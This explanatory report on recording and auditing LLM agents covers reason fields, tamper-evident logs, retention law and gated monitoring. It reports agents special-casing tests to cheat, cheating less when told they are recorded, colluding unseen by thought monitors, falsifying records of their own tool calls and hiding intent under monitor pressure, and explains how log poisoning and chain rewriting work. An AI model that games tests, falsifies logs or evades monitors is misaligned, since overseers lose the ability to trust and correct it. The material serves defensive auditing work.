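Wei and colleagues added a "think" field to try to make the arguments more accurate. They tested seven models with and without the field on ToolBench, a benchmark built from over 16,000 real web services. The field raised the average share of tasks completed by 1.7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the other five models' gains fell in between. When GPT-4o compared arguments written with and without the field, it preferred those written with it in 69.6% of cases and those written without it in 18.2%. The cases where the field did worse typically involved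 simple tools with one argument.

This is good evidence that an explanation field can change tool calls, but Wei and colleagues didn't test a plain "reason" field. They refined the field's wording over five rounds and asked for separate reasons for complicated arguments. Their models were from 2024, and a newer model that already reasons before each call may gain less from the field.

A new field also lengthens the tool's description, and descriptions affect how often models use tools. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) tested small open-weight models with three versions of a tool description. On one set of tasks, Microsoft's Phi-4 called the tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of runs, depending on the version. Moving the description into the system prompt also changed call rates substantially. Adding a sentence about reasons could have a smaller effect than these changes,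 but an effect can't be ruled out.

More deliberation doesn't always help either. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that had to deliberate before acting with agents that could choose whether to. Required deliberation multiplied the odds of failure by 1.10, which would raise a 20% failure rate to about 21.6%. The paper suggests that deliberating kept the agents' attention on the temptation they were supposed to resist. Writing a one-line reason is a lighter requirement, so this result is better read as a sign of possible risk than as an estimate of its effect.

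A company can avoid most of this by asking for the explanation at the end. After each run, when the agent had no tools left and could no longer change its work, Ghosh asked it to tell the user what it had changed, why, and anything else they should know. In all 55 runs where an agent had cheated, its report named the cheat. In the text they wrote during the run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned none of their 52 cheats. The request invited disclosure, and other models may disclose less. An explanation written afterwards can also be wrong about what caused the agent's actions.

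If the company wants the agent to record a reason before each call, it should treat the reason field as part of the agent and test the two together.

### Logs the agent can read

Some harnesses save transcripts where the agent can open them. Suppose the invoice agent's transcripts go into a subfolder of the invoice folder. On its next run, the agent lists the folder and reads last month's transcript. That transcript still contains the planted paragraph from an invoice that somebody has since deleted, so the agent is exposed to the attack again. The agent might also read that a hook denied an email because it gave no business reason, and include a reason the first time it tries to send a similar email.

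Agents that manage computer systems read logs, and outsiders can often write to those logs by sending requests. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites experiments in which attackers used such requests to plant misleading text in a system's monitoring data. The agents read it and compromised their own clusters. Cleaning the data before the agents read it blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance. The attackers planted the text in operational data rather than in the agents' transcripts, but misleading text in a transcript could have the same effect if the transcript is fed back into an agent's context.

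Ghosh tested whether agents tamper with their own transcripts. Sonnet 5.5 ran 40 tasks with its transcript in a hidden folder that it could edit, and half the runs included a notice that a reviewer would read the transcript. No command in any run named the folder. With 40 runs, the true rate of tampering could still be as high as 8.8%. Since the model never opened the transcript, the test doesn't show how it would behave after reading one.

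By contrast, METR found that some agents in the July attack on Hugging Face falsified recorded tool calls. These agents worked for much longer and expected a grader to read their transcripts, so they had more opportunity and more reason to experiment.

The remedy is to keep the record on a system the agent can't read. An agent that needs logs for its work can have a cleaned copy, which the harness should treat as untrusted text, like any web page.

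### Telling an agent that it is observed

Ghosh's main experiment tested what an agent does when it learns that it is being recorded. The tasks were short programming problems in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer. No correct solution could pass that test, so the agent could pass only by cheating, which it did by adding a special case to its code that returned the wrong answer. Sonnet 5.5 attempted the same 60 tasks several times, with one sentence of its system prompt changed. It also attempted 30 ordinary versions, so Ghosh could check whether honest work suffered.

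| Sentence added | Cheats on 60 impossible tasks | Passes on 30 ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 29 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript to check for cheating | 8 | 29 |
| A person will review the work afterwards | 6 | 28 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 | 29 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 | 28 |

With the recording notice, the model stopped cheating on 16 tasks and didn't start cheating on any. If the notice had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance that all 16 would go in this direction is 0.5^16, or about 0.000015. Ghosh later ran the two conditions side by side and found 24 cheats without the notice and six with it.

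Ghosh recorded every run, including those without a notice, so the experiment measures the effect of telling the agent that it is being recorded. Silent recording evidently didn't prevent the original 22 cheats.

The model might have moved its cheating somewhere unrecorded. To check, Ghosh gave the model another command line, falsely described as unrecorded. The model cheated on four of 60 tasks and never used the "private" command line to write the cheat. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a return to the original rate, but it had only a 41% chance of detecting a shift half that large.

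It isn't clear why the notices worked. The most effective sentence stated a rule and mentioned no observer, so the others may have worked partly by reminding the model of what it was supposed to do. Ghosh's data can't distinguish that effect from the model expecting to be caught. The results also come from one model and one kind of cheating, and Ghosh wrote the recording software.

Other experiments found weaker or unexpected effects. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) told agents making market decisions that somebody would monitor their behaviour, their thoughts or both. Collusion generally fell slightly. However, one agent, whose prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, colluded significantly more when told that its thoughts would be monitored. Its reasoning text looked no more collusive than before, so a monitor that read only that text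 would have missed the change.

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), agents shared a chat. Telling them that a human auditor reviewed it doubled the number of posts about their own tasks. Most of these posts pointed out a contradictory test. The agents may have seen the chat as an official place to report problems. They also cheated slightly less, but that comparison was exploratory.

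Telling agents that they are monitored can also change how they write. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2 about whether AI is conscious, and varied what the prompt said about observers. Between the first and last rounds, the variety of words grew by about 24–25% when the prompt announced monitoring and evaluation, 22% when the monitor was an AI system, and 18% when researchers were only an audience. The agents had no actions to take, so this is evidence about style, which matters to a company whose monitor looks for particular words.

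Telling a model it is in a test has a similar effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how models' own values bias their answers. Adding a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost every model tested. Models may also recognise a test without being told. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. An agent's logs may therefore show better behaviour in a test than in real work.

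An agent can discover that it is being recorded even if nobody tells it. The model may see a tool called "audit_log", a field labelled "reason for compliance" or an error message from a hook. An agent with a command line could list the running programs and find the monitor. To learn what a new recorder reveals, the company can search the saved contexts for the recorder's name and for words such as "audit" and "recorded".

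A company that wants its tests to predict real work should use the same wording about recording in both. It may well decide to include a recording notice everywhere, since a single sentence is easy to add and might reduce misconduct. But if it adds the notice around the same time as a model update and then sees fewer violations, it shouldn't conclude that the update made the agent safer.

### Training on logged reasoning

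Saving a model's reasoning doesn't change the model. Training on what was saved can, and the effect may appear only in a later version.

Baker and colleagues found that their monitor caught far more cheating when it could read reasoning text. They also studied training that rewards a model for satisfying such a monitor. According to Ghosh's summary of their result, too much of this pressure teaches the model to hide its intent while it continues to cheat. The log then looks better but is less useful to investigators.

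A developer can create some of this pressure just by cleaning its training data. Suppose it has logs of 1,000 runs, of which 100 broke a rule, and the reasoning text mentioned the violation in 60 of those 100. A monitor that reads the text flags these 60, and the developer deletes them and trains the next model on the other 940. Violations fall from 10% of the data to about 4%, but the reasoning text doesn't mention the violation in any of the 40 that remain.

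A company that rents its model can put milder pressure on it through prompts. Wei and colleagues propose adjusting tool descriptions so that the model's stated reasons resemble human-written explanations. Their score also rewards correct tool-call arguments. But a company that picks the description that produces the most convincing reasons may get reasons that don't reflect what led to the call. A debugging log could also become training data, since Wei and colleagues suggest storing the reasons and later using them to build training sets.

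To avoid this, a developer can base rewards on actions and results, and keep both the reasoning text and the monitor's verdicts out of decisions about what to train on. The developer then gives up a useful signal about cheating that doesn't show up in the results. Developers who decide to use the signal anyway should keep another monitor out of training and test it on known violations whenever the model changes. If it catches fewer of them while the model's actions are no better, the reasoning text has become less informative.

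### Passive and blocking capture

A passive recorder such as AgentSight copies the activity it observes and lets the agent continue. Aegis is a blocking recorder, so it holds each call until it has decided whether to allow it.

| Situation | Passive capture | Blocking capture |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | The call goes ahead whether or not the recorder saves an entry | The call waits for the recorder |
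| Harmless call looks dangerous | Somebody reviews it later | The agent receives a denial or waits for a person |
| Recorder crashes | The agent continues and the log has a gap | The agent stops, or continues unrecorded, depending on the settings |
| Recorder can't keep up | It may drop entries | Calls may time out |

A blocking recorder is designed to change the agent's behaviour, and it also affects what the agent does after the blocked call. The denial enters the context, and the model responds to it. In the invoice trace, the model responded by adding a business reason. The log of such a run therefore shows an agent adapting to its recorder. A false alarm can change the rest of a run in the same way.

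Recorder failure needs more thought than normal operation. Suppose the recorder in front of the mail tool crashes and the company has chosen to block unrecorded calls. If the harness returns an ordinary error, the model may look for another way to finish the task, such as sending the email from the command line, which may have no recorder. It would be safer for the harness to end the run or pause it until the recorder works again.

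The danger with passive capture is that the recorder can fail without anyone noticing. An empty hour in the log could mean that the agent was idle or that the recorder was broken. If the recorder writes a short entry every minute, even when nothing happens, an investigator can tell which.

An attacker can also try to overload the recorder by making the agent produce a huge number of events. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats this flooding as an unsolved problem. A passive recorder might bury the one entry that matters, while a blocking one might halt the agent.

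The invoice company could use blocking capture for emails and passive capture for file reads. If every brief fault in the logger stopped the agent, somebody would probably switch the logger off.

### Testing an agent with recording on and off

To find out whether recording changes what its agent does, a company can run a set of realistic tasks in an isolated copy of the system. It runs each task many times, turning recording on or off at random for each run. Randomising within each task keeps hard tasks from ending up mostly in one group. Some tasks should include planted instructions or tempting shortcuts, because recording may change how the agent handles these even if it doesn't affect routine work.

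The company should alternate the two groups over the same days, because a provider could change a model between two batches. When Ghosh repeated 20 of the original tasks after the other conditions had finished, the model cheated on ten of them, compared with six the first time, though that difference could be chance.

The company still needs some data from the group with recording off to compare the two groups. It can measure success from the final state of the files and the messages stored on a test mail server. To measure tool choice, it can have the simulated tools count their calls. These counters must be identical in both groups and invisible to the agent. The experiment therefore compares full recording with this minimal recording.

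Three outcomes matter most:

- **Success.** The company compares the share of runs that complete the task correctly.
- **Tool choice.** It compares how often each tool was used, and could apply Bühler and colleagues' similarity score to the counts. If runs are less similar across the two groups than within them, recording may have changed the agent's methods. To judge whether the gap is larger than chance, the company can shuffle the on and off labels many times and recalculate it.
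- **Refusals.** Somebody who doesn't know which group a run came from counts the cases where the agent declined to act.

The number of runs depends on how small a change the company wants to detect. Suppose the agent succeeds in 80% of runs without recording, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 75%, using the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives the number of runs in each group:

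n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The same formula gives the other rows in the table.

| Change to detect | Runs per group |
|---|---|
| Success falls from 80% to 70% | About 290 |
| Success falls from 80% to 75% | About 1,090 |
| Success falls from 80% to 78% | About 6,500 |
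| Refusals rise from 1% to 2% | About 2,310 |

With ten runs per group, as in the AgentSpy timing test, success would have to fall from 80% to about 27% for the experiment to have the same chance of detecting the drop.

A test with 1,090 runs per group is expensive but possible. Bühler and colleagues' 240 timing runs used 730 million tokens and 20 hours of agent time. At that rate, the 2,180 runs in both groups would use about 6.6 billion tokens and 180 hours, though many could run in parallel. Shorter tasks cost much less. All of Ghosh's experiments together cost $317.75 in model charges. They needed only 60 tasks because the notices had a large effect.

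If the company finds a difference, it can look for the cause by repeating the test with one feature at a time, such as the reason field or live redaction. It should also run some tasks in which the recorder fails halfway, since the resulting errors may change the agent's behavior even if a working recorder doesn't.

To show that recording is harmless, the company should decide beforehand how large a fall in the success rate it could accept, then check whether the results rule out a larger one. Finding no significant difference isn't enough. If each group succeeded in 80% of its 1,090 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 3.4 percentage points in each direction. That would rule out a five-point fall in success on these tasks, but not a two-point one.

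## How should the record be stored, protected and read?

A log of every stage is of little use if someone can change it before an investigation. An attacker who controls the invoice agent, an administrator hiding a mistake, or the agent itself might do so. Some agents in the July attack on Hugging Face falsified the records of their own tool calls.

### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection against changes on four levels:

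| Level | Protection | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with write access can change an entry without leaving a sign |
| 1 | Append-only | The storage accepts new entries but won't delete or reorder old ones |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Each entry depends on the one before it, so changing one breaks the links that follow |
| 3 | Signed | The writer signs entries with a private key, and an outsider can check them without relying on the writer's system |

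Few agents rank high on this scale. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed make changes to the record detectable. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents write a plain log file, which a malicious tool can overwrite. They tried to tamper with four agents' logs just by sending the agents messages, and succeeded with three.

A higher level doesn't replace a lower one. Append-only storage prevents changes to the log, while a hash chain or signature only makes them detectable. If an attacker deletes a signed log from an ordinary disk, the company may notice the log is gone but can't recover what was in it. It therefore makes sense to keep a signed or hash-chained log in append-only storage.

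### A chain of three records

A hash function turns any text into a short digest. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple log that uses digests to link its entries. The program calculates each entry's digest from the entry's contents and the previous entry's digest, and stores both digests in the entry. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous digest.

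Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, whose digests are too long to work out by hand. The same idea works with a toy function. Give each letter its place in the alphabet (a = 1, z = 26), add up the letters in a record, and calculate:

digest = last three digits of (7 × previous digest + letter total)

With a starting value of 0, three records from the invoice run give this chain:

| Record | Text | Letter total | Previous digest | Digest |
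|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read invoice | 105 | 0 | 105 |
| 2 | email supplier | 156 | 105 | 891 |
| 3 | report done | 130 | 891 | 367 |

Suppose an attacker changes record 2 to "email colleague", which has a letter total of 121. A verifier recalculates the digest as 7 × 105 + 121 = 856, finds 891 in the log, and reports a mismatch at record 2. If the attacker replaces 891 with 856, the mismatch moves to record 3, which still has 891 as the previous digest. But the attacker can update record 3 too, changing its digest to 122 and making the whole chain valid again. The change is then detectable only if somebody kept a copy of the original final digest, 367, where the attacker couldn't reach it.

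Unlike SHA-256, the toy function also makes it easy to find two texts with the same digest, for example by rearranging letters.

A secret key makes the chain harder to recalculate. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), each digest also depends on a key, so an attacker without the key can't produce valid replacements. The scheme was tested 100 times on each of five kinds of tampering, including deleting a middle entry and swapping two entries, and it detected all 500 changes. These results show that the code works as designed, but a harness that holds the key can still rewrite its own log without being detected.

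Removing entries from the end, which none of the five kinds of tampering did, is harder to detect. As *BioFirewall* (2026) points out, any opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If an attacker deletes the last of three records, the first two still verify, and the log looks like that of a shorter run. To detect this, the verifier needs the latest digest and the number of entries from an independent source.

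*AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a security check for robots controlled by language models, proposes signing the latest digest at intervals or storing it with a separate service. The interval determines how much recent history an attacker could destroy without immediate detection. If the invoice company saves the digest elsewhere on the hour, someone who takes over the log at 2:50 can rewrite everything since 2:00. The company could shorten this window by also saving the digest after every outgoing email. *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests keeping the digest in cloud storage that prevents files from being overwritten or in a transparency log, an append-only list that outsiders can check.

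Nian and colleagues note that signing a log late protects it only from that moment on. For example, a signature on OpenAI's copy of the message board could not have ruled out earlier edits by agents with administrator access.

Logs can also lose entries by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that a ledger silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31.32% when eight did. The invoice agent requests forty file reads in one response, so it could have the same problem if each read wrote its own entry. A single process that receives all the entries and writes them in order should prevent this.

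### Why a valid chain can be incomplete

If the harness never writes an entry for an email, the chain has no broken link to reveal the omission. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, therefore states that the recorder does not try to guarantee a complete log.

Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's log contains three external emails. The log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes verification, but the mail gateway recorded four emails from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Checking the agent's log alone could not reveal the gap, because the log would be identical whether or not the agent had sent a fourth email.

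Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with a real coding agent, aider. They modified its harness to keep a false record as the agent ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The harness also kept a hash chain over the record, and the chain verified in all 28 runs.

Gaps also occur without tampering. When a model sent several tool calls in one reply, the coding agent SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this reason, or because of an invalid argument, in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues found these gaps only because they kept a second record outside the harness.

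This second record, called a ledger, covers all traffic between the harness and the model, the processes that start, and the files that change. Software compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions to find events missing from the harness's record and entries in it that have no match in the ledger because they were invented or changed.

Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for this comparison before doing 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. They then altered copies of the records, and the software found 64 of the 66 alterations. In the 84 unaltered records, it reported no inventions or changes. It reported omitted calls in 15 of them, and SWE-agent had in fact dropped those calls.

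Careful reading was much less effective. On a separate set of 115 altered records, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 49% as altered and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, recognised 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

The ledger can also miss tampering by the harness. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the recorded model traffic contained the false result. The process record still had the test's true exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed. But an exit code shows only whether a program succeeded, so it would not reveal that a harness had altered the text of an invoice before passing it to the model.

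A dishonest operator could also rewrite the ledger. Dai and colleagues addressed this by retrieving the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. The experiments covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, so the error rates could differ for longer runs, but the basic reason for keeping a second record doesn't depend on them.

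The invoice company could use a gateway's log to check the harness's record of model calls, and the mail service's log to check its record of emails. It should give the agent its own mail account, so that an email missing from the harness's record can't be one a person sent. How much a check requires depends on the claim. To disprove that a person approved every email, the company needs only a complete log of approvals and one email in the mail service's log without an approval. To support it, the company has to match every email to an approval and show that the agent had no other way of sending mail.

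### Storing the log away from the agent

Zhang and colleagues keep their agents' traces in an isolated environment. Agents can add entries but can't read or change existing ones. Dai and colleagues also blocked every network route out of the agent's environment except their logging proxy. No attempt to connect another way succeeded in the 84 runs.

The invoice company could isolate the log by keeping it in a separate cloud account. The harness would have a credential that lets it add entries but not read, change or delete them, and the people who run the agent would not administer the log account. The log service should also record when each entry arrives, because a compromised harness could backdate its own timestamps.

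An attacker who stole the harness's credential could then add false entries but not remove true ones. Isolation doesn't ensure that entries are true, so the company still needs to compare them with a second record.

### How much text to keep

Consider an agent that makes 200 model calls, each of which adds 600 tokens to the context. The first request contains 600 tokens and the last contains 120,000. If the company saves the whole context every time, it stores:

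600 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 600 × 20,100 = 12,060,000 tokens

Suppose a run makes 200 model calls, and each adds 600 tokens to the context. A log that saves the full context at every call stores about 12 million tokens, while one that saves only the additions stores 120,000. At about four characters per token, that is roughly 48 MB against 0.48 MB. Doubling the number of calls doubles the additions but roughly quadruples the full copies.

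Saving only additions works as long as the harness only appends to the context. Many harnesses also summarise long conversations, trim old tool results or change the list of tools. Suppose the harness replaces the context at call 150 with a summary that leaves out the planted paragraph. An investigator who joined the additions together would wrongly conclude that the model still had the paragraph in its context at call 160.

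The harness should save a full copy of the context whenever it changes the context in any way other than appending to it. Copies from before and after a summary would also show what the summary kept. Pirch and colleagues regard summarising as a sensitive step because planted text can survive it and influence the agent later.

Regular snapshots limit how much of the record is affected if an addition goes missing. Snapshots taken every 50 calls would contain 30,000, 60,000, 90,000 and 120,000 tokens. The snapshots and additions together would total 420,000 tokens, about 3.5% of the tokens in the full copies.

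The harness can also save a digest of the full context at every call, which takes only 32 bytes with SHA-256. An investigator who rebuilds the context from the additions can hash the result and compare the two digests. If they differ, either the log is missing something or the harness made a change it didn't log.

A second record doesn't have to be much larger than the first. Dai and colleagues calculate that their ledger needs 1.08 times the storage of the records it checks. In practice it took 2.78 times as much, because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole log file at every step and the ledger kept each version.

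### Redaction, access and erasure

Full contexts contain whatever the agent reads, which for the invoice agent includes names, addresses and bank details. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with the data minimisation principle in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They list redaction, access limits and cryptographic methods as possible answers, but haven't established which keep enough detail for an audit.

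One reasonable arrangement is to give analysts a redacted copy for everyday searches and keep the original encrypted, accessible to only a few investigators. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default and can disclose them one at a time. With a system like this, the invoice company could show an outside auditor the mail call and the invoice with the planted paragraph without revealing the other 39 invoices. The company should also log who opens an original.

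If the company deletes a text but keeps its digest, it can still use the digest to confirm a copy. If a supplier later produces the invoice, the company can hash its text, and the digests will match if the text is exactly the same. A match would show that the log once held that text, but not that the invoice was genuine or that its text influenced the model. No one can reconstruct the invoice from the digest. If the company redacted the text before hashing it, the digest will match only the redacted version.

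Digests of short texts also leak information, because an attacker can hash guesses and compare the results with the digest. An invoice total below €100,000 has only ten million possible values in cents, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in seconds. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, and deleting that value when it deletes the text.

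*aiAuthZ* describes how to erase text without breaking a hash chain. Each entry's digest covers the decision about a tool call and a digest of its contents, rather than the encrypted contents. When the retention period ends, the system clears the contents, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry recording the erasure. The chain still verifies because everything it covers is still there. Keeping the digests may not satisfy a person's legal right to erasure, especially if somebody could guess the original text.

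After the erasure, the invoice company could still prove that a hook had allowed a mail call, but it could no longer read the planted paragraph. To read it, the company would have had to discover the problem before the retention period ended.

### What the law and official guidance require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of these systems must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Providers, which develop these systems or put them on the market, must also keep the logs they control, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

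None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, and according to the law firm Cooley it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
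| Products covered by Annex I, such as machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to. An agent that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk. The invoice company may never have to meet the six-month minimum, because an agent that totals invoices probably isn't high-risk, but the company could still adopt that minimum. In the earlier example, a six-month log would still have contained the run when the company learned of the April email at the end of July.

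The minimum also doesn't permit a company to keep everything indefinitely. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes it as a baseline for planning retention, alongside the GDPR's limits on storing personal data. A company that wants to keep full contexts for two years must justify holding the personal data in them for that long.

OpenAI and Anthropic often keep API prompts for only about 30 days, or not at all, so a company can't rely on the model provider's copies to fill a six-month gap. If it wants to use them as an independent check, as Dai and colleagues did, it should retrieve and compare them soon after the run.

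*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* points to two controls that bear on agents' logs in SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). AU-9 covers protecting audit information from unauthorised changes and deletion, and AC-5 covers dividing duties between people. NIST's recent AI drafts have a different focus. Zhao reports that a July 2026 draft, AI 300-1, covers documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. An August draft, AI 200-2, covers evaluation.

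A more directly relevant draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, would require agents' audit records to be tamper-evident and to contain at least seven fields. According to Zhao, these fields include the action the agent requested but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. A log with only the minimum fields would therefore show that the invoice agent sent an email, but not to whom. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

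### Reading only the risky parts

A person or program also has to read the log, which can be expensive, as METR's analysis of the July transcripts showed. Models can help read it. Given an agent's record, the three models that Dai and colleagues tested correctly named the fault in 74–91% of runs. But all three overestimated the share of their evidence that came from sources other than the agent's own statements, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

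In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a study of whether a model could read less and still catch most harmful behaviour. Their system checks each action against simple rules, called a gate, before the action runs. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command that fits a pattern. Others match a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something out. If a rule matches, a model reads the action together with the recent trace and labels it benign, suspicious or malicious. The system flags the run after one malicious label or three suspicious ones.

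Zhang and colleagues used the same model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to tune the rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, and kept a revision only if it raised this score:

score = detection rate − false alarm rate − 0.1 × (tokens used / tokens used before tuning)

In the final round, for example, the score was 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.1 × (15.7 / 34.3) ≈ 0.83.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the system on recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of workplace tasks. The test set had 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones, all from tasks not used for tuning.

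| Method | Unsafe runs detected | False alarms | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47.8k |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34.0k |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14.6k |

The tuned gate used 69% fewer tokens than auditing every action. It caught 59 unsafe runs instead of 66 and raised four false alarms instead of eight. That could be a good trade for routine monitoring, but a company that needs to catch every attempt to send data outside might reasonably audit every action.

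Zhang and colleagues made the unusual choice to count a trace as detected whenever Anthropic's safety systems refused to process it. This rule is sensible in practice, since the refusals mostly concerned harmful runs, but 14 of the tuned gate's 59 detections are based only on refusals. Without them, its detection rate could be as low as 55.6%, compared with 64.2% for auditing every action.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain. On a separate validation set, tuning raised it from 12.1% to 24.2%, even though many of the set's tasks had appeared in the tuning data. False alarms matter more when unsafe runs are rare. If 10 of a company's 10,000 runs were unsafe, the tuned gate, at its test-set rates, would catch about seven of them and wrongly flag about 590 safe runs. Auditing every action would catch about eight and wrongly flag about 1,180.

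In two simulated attacks on groups of agents, the gated system flagged all 20 attack runs and none of the 20 benign ones, and used over 80% fewer tokens than a full audit. The benign runs were easy because the gate sent almost none of their actions to the auditor. All of these tests assume that nobody has tampered with the traces, so a company would need protected storage to expect similar results.

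The model caught ten unsafe runs only when it audited every action. In five of them, the gated system audited the relevant actions but judged them too mildly. In the other five, the gate skipped the action that would have triggered detection. The skipped actions were a dependency upgrade, a call from Python code, a final report and two browser clicks.

The benchmark logged the clicks without the text of the button or link, so the gate's rules had nothing to match. The full audit still flagged both runs, perhaps because the model could use the rest of the trace to work out what was happening. Simple rules depend more on what each entry contains. If the log had recorded that the agent clicked a button labelled "Delete project", for instance, even a basic rule could have sent the click to the auditor.
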